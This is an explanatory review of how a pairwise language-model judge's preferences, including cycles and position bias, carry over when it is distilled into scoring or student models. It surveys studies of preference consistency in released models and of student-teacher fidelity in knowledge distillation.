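The log-odds of choosing A over B, log[P(A,B) / P(B,A)], then equal s_A − s_B. These differences cancel around any loop of options: (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the converse, so scores can exactly reproduce a set of choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. The teacher's log-odds are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, which sum to 2.64, so no set of scores fits them.

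Training finds the scores whose implied preferences are closest to the teacher's. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the standard Bradley-Terry loss on individual verdicts equals the average KL divergence over the compared pairs, up to a constant and a fixed factor. With enough data, a student trained on sampled verdicts therefore reaches the same scores as one trained on the teacher's soft labels.

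The gradient on an option's score adds up, over its opponents, the student's winning probability minus the teacher's. Training stops when these sums are zero. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain, each option's expected number of wins is then the same for the student as for the teacher. This is enough to solve the example by hand. The teacher's expected wins against the other two options are:

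- A: 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2
- B: 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9
- C: 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9

B and C have equal wins, so they get equal scores and the student chooses between them at 50–50. A's 1.2 wins must then be split equally between B and C, so the student chooses A over each with probability 0.6.

| Choice | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B over C | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The student's preferences are transitive, but it has weakened one of the teacher's three preferences, erased another and reversed the third. Its probabilities also diverge from the teacher's by an average of 0.085 nats per comparison, which further training cannot remove. The ranking A, B, C would have matched two of the teacher's three preferences, but the loss measures the distance between probabilities rather than the number of preferences that match.

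The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their average chance of beating another option. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley-Terry training produces this ranking when the data are unlimited and cover all pairs equally, and the model can give each option any score.

The Borda ranking can differ from the teacher's even when the teacher has no cycles. In an example by Xing, the teacher's log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, which correspond to probabilities of about 60%, 60% and 88%. The teacher prefers A to both other options, but B's large margin over C gives it 1.28 expected wins to A's 1.20, so the scoring student ranks B first. Distilling a pairwise judge into a scoring model therefore guarantees transitive preferences but may not preserve the teacher's order.

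Training on only the teacher's top choice in each contest, instead of on soft labels, changes the result. Halpern and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry training on majority verdicts ranks options by the number of contests they win (the Copeland rule). In Xing's example A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the student recovers the teacher's order but learns nothing about how strong each preference was. In the cycle every option wins one contest, so the student becomes indifferent among all three, whereas soft labels would have put A first.

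The choice of training pairs matters even more. If the developer leaves out C against A, the student fits the other two comparisons perfectly, ranks A first, and prefers A to C with probability 90%, compared with the teacher's 40%. Without A against B, the student ranks B first, and without B against C, it ranks C first. The loss is zero in all three cases, so the developer could not detect the disagreement from the training results.

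These limits arise because a scoring model has so few parameters. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that a scoring model of n options has n − 1 free parameters, while the complete set of pairwise probabilities has n(n − 1)/2. For ten options, that is 9 against 45. Changing the formula that turns scores into choices does not help much. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) shows that any model that adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

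If the noise differs between options, cycles become possible again. Makhijani and Ugander illustrate this with Efron's dice, four dice numbered so that each beats the next two times in three, and the fourth beats the first equally often. A judge that gives each reply a spread of possible scores could behave like these dice, but this seems rare in practice. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 score replies this way. When they compared replies by which would more often get the higher score, at most 0.6% of triples were intransitive.

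### Which contradictions training averages out

A teacher that samples its answers will sometimes contradict itself by chance. Suppose it prefers A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with probability 0.7, and A to C with probability 0.8. These probabilities are transitive, but if the developer samples one verdict for each pair, the three verdicts form a cycle 17% of the time. A student trained on many such verdicts approaches the teacher's probabilities and has no cycle, because the loss is lowest at the average of the labels, where independent errors cancel.

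Some averaging happens even with a single label per pair, because a network also learns from similar pairs. Liu and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of human verdicts on summaries and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the result. Training raised the share of five-option sets without a cycle from 81.1% to 91.9%, above the 87.6% in the labels themselves. Training on labels with all contradictions removed gave 95.4%, but that dataset was also twice as large, so noise may not explain the whole gap.

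Contradictions that depend on wording or position do not cancel in this way. Suppose a teacher has consistent underlying preferences, with log-odds of 0.5 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 1.0 for A over C, but adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever reply comes first. If the training prompts always list A before B, B before C and C before A, the teacher favors the first reply each time, with probabilities of 88%, 88% and 62%. The student then learns a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it learns this cycle more precisely with more samples.

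Averaged over both orders of each pair, the teacher's probabilities are 57% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 65% for A over C, which are transitive. A scoring student receives each reply alone, without its position in the pair, so it can only fit these averages. A pairwise student receives both replies in order, so it can copy the teacher's position bias and learn to choose A over B 88% of the time when A comes first and 27% when A comes second. A developer can avoid this by averaging the teacher's probabilities over both orders and using the average as the target for both prompts.

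Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such averaging can remove many cycles. When Llama 3.1 reasoned before comparing replies and they combined its two final verdicts, one for each order, 23.4% of triples were intransitive. When they averaged its probabilities before taking a verdict, the rate fell to 4.0%. Part of the drop probably comes from how they counted, because conflicting verdicts cancel to a tie and their definition treats some triples with ties as intransitive.

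In other cases averaging itself creates the cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but that the trained model does not see, such as who gave a verdict or which criterion they applied. A teacher that randomly judges by accuracy, clarity or brevity can behave like the earlier model, which switched between the orderings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B and whose average choices formed a cycle. A pairwise student learns this cycle, while a scoring student becomes indifferent between the three replies. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly explains cycles in human preferences as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons.

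Systematic error need not produce contradictions. If a teacher favours concise replies, and its bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each such reply, the bias acts like part of the reply's score. Xing shows that Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a bias exactly. A student that learns this bias would pass every test of transitivity, order and negation.

Much of the inconsistency in released models appears to be systematic. When a teacher's contradictions are systematic, drawing more verdicts from it makes the student copy them more accurately. Varying the order and wording of the prompts and averaging the targets is more likely to remove them.

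### Whether removing a cycle is an improvement

Those who favour removing cycles see them as errors. Many programs that rank replies use a sorting method that infers most comparisons by transitivity instead of making them, so cycles can make the final order depend on where the sorting starts. Liu and colleagues compared two judges in such a program. Phi-3-mini agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo but was more transitive, and its final rankings correlated slightly better with human ones (0.339 against 0.335, or 0.380 against 0.363 after correcting for position bias). In the experiment with reversed labels, removing the contradictions left agreement with people almost unchanged, at 70.1% instead of 70.3%. Wang and colleagues also treat transitivity as generally desirable and a sign of a more capable judge, but add that a fully general model of preferences must be able to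 represent cycles.

Other researchers argue that a cycle can carry information. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) prefer to model cycles rather than revise inconsistent comparisons or replace them with a nearby consistent set, as analysts often do. Studies of human choice have repeatedly reported cycles, though researchers dispute how common they are. Halpern and colleagues similarly argue that conflicting verdicts in pooled human feedback may come from people with different values, whereas standard training treats them as noisy measurements of one shared opinion. Reducing such verdicts to a single score hides how the conflict was settled.

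Scores can leave out part of a teacher's preferences, as the first teacher's cycle shows. Its scoring student puts A first and ties B and C for last, but a system that always gave reply A would lose to C in 60% of the teacher's comparisons. Nash learning instead uses the pairwise probabilities directly to look for a mixture of replies that no single reply beats more than half the time. For this teacher, the mixture is A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2, so Nash learning gives C most often even though the scores tie it for last.

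A developer loses more by removing cycles when the cyclic part of the preferences is larger. Xing splits the log-odds into a part that scores can express and a cyclic remainder, and measures the remainder's share of the total squared size. This share is 83% in the example teacher. It was 4.2% in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison on these votes, compared with 0.12 bits for the example teacher. The cyclic part of a model's preferences could be larger or smaller than in these votes, because the votes come from people and pool many users and prompts, which can itself create cyclic patterns.

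A small cyclic part also does not necessarily produce a cycle. In an example from Singh and Davidov, the transitive part of the preferences puts a margin of α between neighbours and 2α between the first and last of three options. Adding a cyclic part of size β raises both neighbouring margins to α + β and lowers the outer one to 2α − β. The outer preference reverses, creating a cycle, only when β is greater than 2α. Below that point, the cyclic part changes the margins but not the order.

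A developer can get some evidence about a cycle by asking the teacher again with the options in both orders and in several wordings. If the cycle disappears when the answers are averaged, it was probably an artefact of the prompts, and little is lost by removing it. If it persists, it may reflect several criteria that favour different options. The developer then has to choose between making the student consistent and making it agree with the teacher, because a transitive student must differ from its teacher on at least one pair in every cycle.

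## How consistent released models are

The consistency a student can inherit depends on its teacher's consistency. Depending on the test, researchers have found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples or in 40% of small sets of moral choices. Much of this gap comes from differences in what they count and which options they ask about.

### Larger models form fewer cycles

The main evidence that language models have consistent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The descriptions form 124,750 pairs, so an algorithm picked the comparisons likely to be most informative. The researchers presented each chosen pair in both orders, allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply, and turned the replies into a choice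 probability.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x,y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. This formula gives the outcome with the higher mean a probability above 50% whatever the variances, so its predictions are transitive. Its accuracy on comparisons left out of the fit therefore indicates how close a model's choices come to a single ranking.

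Accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, the study's measure of capability. The researchers also drew random triples of outcomes and estimated the chance that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. That chance fell steeply as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest, compared with 25% for random answers.

Two features of the design make a low cycle rate easier to reach. The outcomes are very diverse, so the model probably prefers one outcome by a wide margin in many pairs, and such preferences rarely reverse. Averaging over both orders also hides position bias. A model that always picks the first option gets a probability of 50% on every pair, which looks like indifference instead of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues tracked this separately through the average confidence of the choices, which also rose with capability.

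### Better versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming seven-rung ladders. They kept only ladders whose order GPT-5.5 could reproduce. Sixteen model configurations then compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. This gives seven win rates for each ladder and statement, which should never fall as the outcome improves.

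On average, 59.5% of these curves passed, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when the models saw two rungs of the same ladder side by side, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose correctly in 99.0% of the direct comparisons, but only 41.3% of its curves passed. In the curves that failed, a better version won less often than a worse one against the same statement.

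The test is strict because a curve fails if it dips even once. If the six steps of a curve were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of steps go in the right direction.

The test is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. A model that always picked the first option would win half its comparisons on every rung and score 100%. This may have helped Opus 4.6, which had the highest score. Its average curve was nearly flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any configuration. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained. The researchers read its preferences directly from token probabilities, which almost never tie, so even a tiny dip would count as a failure. Its curves otherwise rose about as smoothly as those of the best models.

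Failures were most common on contested subjects. Without reasoning, an average of 68% of curves passed for outcomes about life and species, but only 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But only three of the 100 ladders concern personal freedom and four life and species, so the averages are based on few examples.

### Preferences stated in dollars

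A model can rank options consistently and still contradict itself about how much better one is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this by giving six models a description of what a traveller or tenant wanted. In some prompts, they asked for the most that the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. In others, they described two priced offers and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

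Both kinds of answer should follow from the same values. Suppose a model says that flight X is worth $400 to the person and flight Y $500. If X costs $300 and Y costs $350, X leaves the person $100 better off and Y $150. The model should then say that Y's price could rise by $50. In general, for items x and y with prices p and q, the answer to the second kind of prompt should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

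where U is the stated value of an item. Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and looked for the values that came closest to reproducing the average answers. They placed no restriction on those values except that a dollar more in price makes an offer a dollar worse.

None of the six models passed the consistency test. The researchers split the questions into nine groups by market and by description of the person. For five models, no set of values could reproduce the average answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the researchers found contradictions in four groups. The typical error of the best fit was 1.6–6.1% of the average price for flights and apartments, and 18.9–44.9% for hotels, which had a different mix of questions.

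The two ways of asking gave reliably different amounts in 42–88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model, but favoured opposite offers in only 2–13%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the amounts differed in 41 comparisons and the favoured offer in six.

The form of the training questions partly determines what a student learns from such a teacher. A student trained on prices for single items would learn a consistent ranking, but it would sometimes choose a different offer than a student trained on comparisons would. Each student could still match the teacher perfectly on its own training prompts.

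### One ranking, several or none

If a model's contradictions are only noise around one ranking, a student can average them out. Chawla and colleagues tested whether the contradictions are noise of this kind in seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair within sets of 50 jokes, 50 people in the path of a runaway car, 50 American cities and 50 radioactive isotopes. The researchers presented each pair in four wordings and both orders, and measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity.

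In nearly every case, this shortfall was larger than sampling noise would produce if the choice probability depended only on the gap between two options' scores. It remained larger when each wording and order was analysed separately. The average excess was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral choices.

This result doesn't rule out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. The test assumes that every option's utility is equally noisy, whereas their model gives each option its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Then A is chosen over B 92% of the time, B over C 63% and A over C 74%. These choices fail strong stochastic transitivity because 74% is less than 92%, but the more frequent choice in each pair still follows the ranking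 A, B, C.

Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent. They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings that also allowed for random answers. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral choices and the isotopes.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found much less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, where each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. Six sets of scenarios, from severe to mild, and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model, or 60 in all. The researchers took the choice probabilities from the first token of each answer and ran three tests:

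| Requirement for a set of 21 comparisons | Sets that pass |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with the more probable choice on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking agrees with every choice, each made with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives exactly these probabilities | 13 of 60 |

A pass rate of 60% on the first test is far above chance, because only 0.24% of the possible outcomes for seven options are transitive. It can also be consistent with a low cycle rate, because seven options contain 35 triples and a single cyclic triple is enough to fail. The 24 failures could occur with as few as 1.1% of all triples being cyclic, although the true share is probably higher because one misplaced preference often creates several cycles.

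The rankings were less stable than one would expect from the pass rate. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the presentation order changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked violations of physical care first of seven in one presentation order and sixth in the other.

The two studies reach different conclusions about mixtures partly because they tested different things. Wasson and colleagues tested whether a mixture reproduces all 21 probabilities exactly, which a single anomalous preference can rule out. Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings predict better than one. They also fitted the mixture to choices pooled over different wordings and orders, so some of their rankings may be specific to particular prompts.

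Averaging can make choices look much more orderly. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the first test and the mixture test. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, had cycles in 11 of the 35 triples, more than random answers would produce on average. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 individual sets.

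This complicates the advice to average a teacher's answers before distilling them. Averaging over both orders of one question removes an artefact of the prompt, but averaging over different scenarios produces a general ranking of principles that the teacher may not follow in any one scenario. A student trained on that ranking would be more consistent than its teacher, but that consistency would come from how the developer chose to average the answers.

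### High accuracy and failed tests

A single ranking can predict a model's choices well even when the model fails stricter tests. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven recent models in four domains. Three domains concerned saving different numbers of people of a given religion, people of a given country, or animals of a given species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 fits.

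Accuracy is an average over pairs, whereas a test of transitivity requires the choices across many pairs to be consistent with each other. If a ranking has a 94.4% chance of predicting each choice correctly, independently of the others, it gets all 21 pairs among seven options right only 30% of the time. In practice, errors tend to occur between options that are nearly tied, where they create fewer cycles.

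Fitting also smooths the data. In Zhou and Ackerman's fits, utility rose almost perfectly with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. Each utility is estimated from comparisons with many other outcomes, so one odd result barely changes it. Ajayi and colleagues looked at each comparison statement separately, which keeps odd results visible. They found the same combination of good prediction and failed consistency within one dataset. A simple formula using only a rung's position and the comparison statement separated the models' choices with an average score of 91.8%, where 50% is chance, yet about 40% of the curves had a dip. With the rung labels shuffled, the score fell to 66.4%.

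The results also depend on which options are compared. In many of Zhou and Ackerman's pairs, the options differ greatly in the number of people saved, which ranges from one to a thousand. Accuracy was highest for religions, at 98.6%, and lowest for policies, at 92.1%. The policy options have no numbers to order them by.

Even when a model's choices are consistent, they may predict little about its other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that the best entry would bring about a particular outcome. In 51.2% of comparisons, judges preferred the work done for an outcome that the model had ranked highly, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt explicitly told the model to make a strong effort, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time over work from the same prompt without that instruction.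 Mazeika and colleagues did find a link between fitted utilities and open-ended choices. When they asked questions such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. So a student that inherits a teacher's fitted utilities may make similar choices without working harder for the outcomes it ranks highly.

### Cycles in judges

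Judges compare answers to the same instruction, which are often close in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to a fixed baseline model's. For each instruction, they had a judge compare every pair of answers from three models in both orders, averaged the preferences over the two orders, and counted how often the results were intransitive.

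When GPT-4-Turbo compared three models, its preferences formed a cycle for 4.0% of instructions if each model was clearly better than the next, and for 8.5% if all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21–23% in every case, close to the rate for random verdicts. Both judges are now old, but the difference between them fits the earlier finding that more capable models form fewer cycles.

Xu and colleagues found that position bias contributes strongly to these cycles but is not the only cause. For stronger judges, averaging over both answer orders worked better than assigning the order at random, reducing cycles by 17–44%. They attribute GPT-3.5-Turbo's high rate of cycles mainly to its inability to tell the answers apart, which makes its choices depend on its biases.

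They also measured contradictions too small to form a cycle. For each pair, they calculated the win rate that Bradley-Terry scores would imply from the other two comparisons, then measured its distance from the judge's actual win rate. Two groups of models had the same cycle rate of 3.98% but average distances of 0.112 and 0.122.

The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. Among 20 models, they found no case in which one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. The win margins still didn't fit a single scale, so changing the baseline changed the ranking. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with human votes in Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. A leaderboard can therefore look transitive even though the judge's verdicts are inconsistent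 on up to one instruction in twelve, and a student judge learns from the individual verdicts, not the averages.

### Released students

Small models sometimes score better than larger ones from the same developer. In the ladder experiment, GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4:

| Curves that never fall | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
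| With reasoning | 58.2% | 74.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation itself may make small models more consistent, but the table gives this little support. Nano is even smaller and would presumably have benefited too, yet it has the lowest score in both rows. The study does not include a student model and its documented teacher together, and the three models may differ in their data and later training as well as in size.

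The experiment by Chawla and colleagues allows a closer comparison because it includes two models of the same size that were developed from the same pretrained model. One is a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek made by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on text from R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. The other is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, developed by Alibaba's Qwen team. The table gives the shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity beyond what noise would explain, in percentage points, so lower is better.

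| Task | Student of R1 | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Moral choices | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| City populations | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Isotope half-lives | 2.1 | 5.5 |

The student was more consistent on three tasks and less consistent on the moral choices, where its shortfall was twice as large. It could contradict itself even on factual questions. The mixture fitted to its answers about cities put Denver third in two rankings and 41st in the main one, while Denver's true position was 19th.

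These differences can't be attributed to R1's preferences, because Chawla and colleagues didn't test R1. The student may have copied R1's contradictions on moral questions or introduced its own. Unlike the other model, the student also reasons before it answers, and reasoning alone can change consistency. In the ladder experiment, turning on reasoning raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

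Agreement between two released models is equally hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, even across model families, and suggest overlapping pretraining data as the cause. In the study of moral principles, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical averaged rankings although they come from different companies. A student could therefore share its teacher's ranking without having learned it from the teacher. Models from the same developer don't always have similar preferences, either. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B produced almost unrelated rankings of the potential victims of the runaway car, with a rank correlation of 0.06.

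To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would need the teacher's choices on the same pairs and a second student for comparison. The second student would start from the same weights and train on the same prompts, but with answers from a different source.

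## How closely students match their teachers in experiments

A student is certain to keep its teacher's ranking only if its errors are small compared with the teacher's margins. Most experiments that measure these errors use classifiers, which label pictures or text. Unlike comparisons of released models, these experiments have a known teacher and a second student as a control, but they don't test preferences directly.

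### Students that could match their teachers but did not

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match its teacher's. They measured fidelity by the average KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities and by agreement, the share of test inputs on which both models have the same top choice. In the main experiments, the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, without correct labels that could have made them differ from the teacher.

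A student's agreement with its teacher should be compared with a baseline, because two accurate models often agree even if neither learned from the other. Models with 75% and 95% accuracy, for example, agree on at least 70% of inputs, however they were trained. Stanton and colleagues therefore also distilled students from a different teacher and measured how often those students agreed with the first teacher.

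| Task | Teacher → student | Agreement on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 → LeNet-5 | over 99% |
| Photos in 100 classes | ResNet-20 → ResNet-20 | 77% |
| Photos in 100 classes | ResNet-56 → ResNet-56 | below 80% |
| Photos in 100 classes | five ResNet-56 → one | up to 86% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | one LSTM → one | 86.5% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | five LSTMs → one | 90.8% |

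LeNet and ResNet are image classifiers, and the number after ResNet is how many layers it has. An LSTM is an older kind of network for text. Students with five teachers learned from the teachers' averaged probabilities. In many cases on the photos, students of a different teacher agreed with the five-network teacher nearly as often as its own students did, which means that much of the agreement came from general competence.

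The film reviews are closest to a pairwise judge's task because they have only two options. If a judge randomly reversed 13.5% of a consistent teacher's verdicts, about 12% of its triples would be cyclic, and fewer if most reversals involved near-ties.

Lack of capacity cannot explain the disagreement, because several students had the same architecture as their teachers. Making students deeper than the teacher's networks raised agreement by at most 3 percentage points. More varied training images also helped only a little.

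Students disagreed with their teachers mainly because training failed to find a good match even on the training data. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of training images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000. A perfect match was possible, since the student could have had the same weights as the teacher. To test how close to those weights the student had to start, Stanton and colleagues started it from a mix of the teacher's final weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter or less of the mix, training settled on a different and worse solution. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%.

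Starting the student from the weights the teacher had before training made no difference (77.1% agreement on new images, against 77.2% from a random start). It is less clear whether this holds for language models. A student and teacher from the same pretrained model may still be close to each other when distillation begins, which could make a good match easier to reach than it was for these image classifiers.

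High agreement on the training data doesn't guarantee high agreement elsewhere. When Stanton and colleagues rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images all at once, a student with the same architecture as its teacher matched its teacher on only 60% of those images. Yet with the five-network teacher, this combination led to better agreement on new images than some methods that produced a closer match on the training data. Developers of a judge could see the same pattern after adding more varied comparisons, so they have to measure fidelity on pairs held out from training.

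### Exaggerated confidence

Average agreement doesn't show whether the differences between student and teacher follow a pattern. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared the two models on each input, using the log-odds each gave the teacher's top choice against all other options combined. In more than 20 combinations of models and data, the students' log-odds were usually more extreme than the teachers'.

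Students exaggerated their teachers' confidence levels in two ways. In the image experiments, when the teacher had little confidence in its top choice, the student often had even less. In most of the language experiments, when the teacher was confident, the student was more so. Both patterns appeared even when the student and teacher had the same architecture. There were exceptions. For example, some language students with a different architecture from their teacher's deviated from it without exaggerating its confidence.

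Nagarajan and colleagues compared confidence in the top choice rather than the order of all the options, but the effect on order can be worked out. If a pairwise student multiplies all its teacher's log-odds by the same number above 1, every verdict and every cycle stays the same. The weak and strong tests of stochastic transitivity also give the same results, because they depend only on which probabilities are larger.

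The ranking by average probability of winning can change even when a student favors the same option as its teacher in every pair. The earlier teacher chose A over each rival 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, so it ranked B first on this measure, with 1.28 expected wins to A's 1.20. A student with three times the teacher's log-odds ranks A first, with 1.54 expected wins to B's 1.23.

If P(A,B) is the probability of choosing A over B, a mixture of consistent rankings must satisfy P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1. A teacher with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 satisfies this, with a total of 0.9. A student that triples the teacher's log-odds would have probabilities of about 0.93, 0.93 and 0.5, which raises the total to about 1.35. So a teacher that switches between several consistent rankings can have a student whose choices no such mixture could produce.

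Exaggeration can reverse preferences when it is centred on a point other than 50%. Suppose the student's log-odds for the teacher's choice are twice the teacher's minus 0.5. A preference of 90% becomes 98%, but one of 55% becomes 47.5%, so the student picks the other option. The low-confidence pattern in the image experiments could also reverse preferences. If a teacher gives its top option 40% and the next 35%, a student that lowers the first to 34% ranks the second higher even if the second stays at 35%.

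Nagarajan and colleagues trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that reduces the loss. In linear regression, it first fits the directions in which the data vary most. After training time t, a model has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−h·t) of the solution's component in a given direction, where h measures how strongly the data vary in that direction. The student learns only a fraction of what the teacher learned, so the two fractions multiply. If both train for t = 3, the teacher learns 95% of a direction with h = 1 and 26% of one with h = 0.1, while the student learns 90% and 7%. A preference that depends on the weaker direction may therefore disappear, as fine detail does in the theory of repeated self-distillation. The proof covers linear regression, but small neural networks showed the same bias.

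Whether a student inherits its teacher's calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, seems to depend on the models. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a small student did not inherit its large teacher's calibration. But when Stanton and colleagues distilled groups of networks, the student that best matched its teacher's predictions was always the best calibrated.

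### Whether a closer match makes a better student

In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested whether accuracy rises and falls with fidelity in language models. If it did, developers could judge fidelity from ordinary test scores. They distilled Qwen 2.5 models of 3 to 14 billion parameters into students of 0.5 to 7 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 into students of 1 and 3 billion. The methods were training on the teacher's text, reverse KL divergence, and a mixture of fixed and student-written text. The control was the same student fine-tuned without a teacher.

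Distillation raised agreement on final answers. Between the smallest Qwen student and the largest teacher, agreement rose from 73.7% to 84.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 50.9% to 54.4% on the harder part of ARC, a school science test. The student's accuracy on MultiArith also rose, from 76% to between 86% and 91% depending on the method. Two models that answer correctly give the same answer, so the extra agreement may come from the student's higher accuracy rather than from copying anything peculiar to its teacher. Agreement on preferences could not arise this way, because preferences have no correct answer.

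Agreement had little positive correlation with performance across the models. The rank correlations were negative on all six mathematics tests, ranging from −0.09 to −0.63. According to the paper's summary, this link is insignificant, but in the detailed results the negative correlations are significant on two of the tests. On eight common-sense tests, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and none was significant.

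"Performance" in these correlations seems to mean the gain from distillation. On MultiArith, the 7-billion-parameter student and its teacher were each right at least 96% of the time, so they must have agreed on more than 92% of problems, compared with 84.7% for the smallest student and its teacher. Final accuracy and agreement therefore rise together as students get larger. The gains shrink with size because larger students have less to learn. This alone could produce a negative correlation, so the result is weak evidence that imitation does harm.

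Ramesh and colleagues also compared the models' written reasoning using BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences two texts share. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's score from 47.3 to 51.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Again, similarity did not correlate significantly with performance on any test. In one example, a student followed its teacher's steps almost exactly but miscopied a number and got the wrong answer. In another, a student reached the right answer by a different route. A judge that writes out its reasons could copy its teacher's style of argument and still give the opposite verdict.

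Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found a much closer link when they varied the amount of training data. Each experiment used two students with the same architecture, one trained on the teacher's probabilities and the other on correct labels. Both saw only a fraction of the data that the teacher had seen. The results on photos in 100 classes were:

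| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

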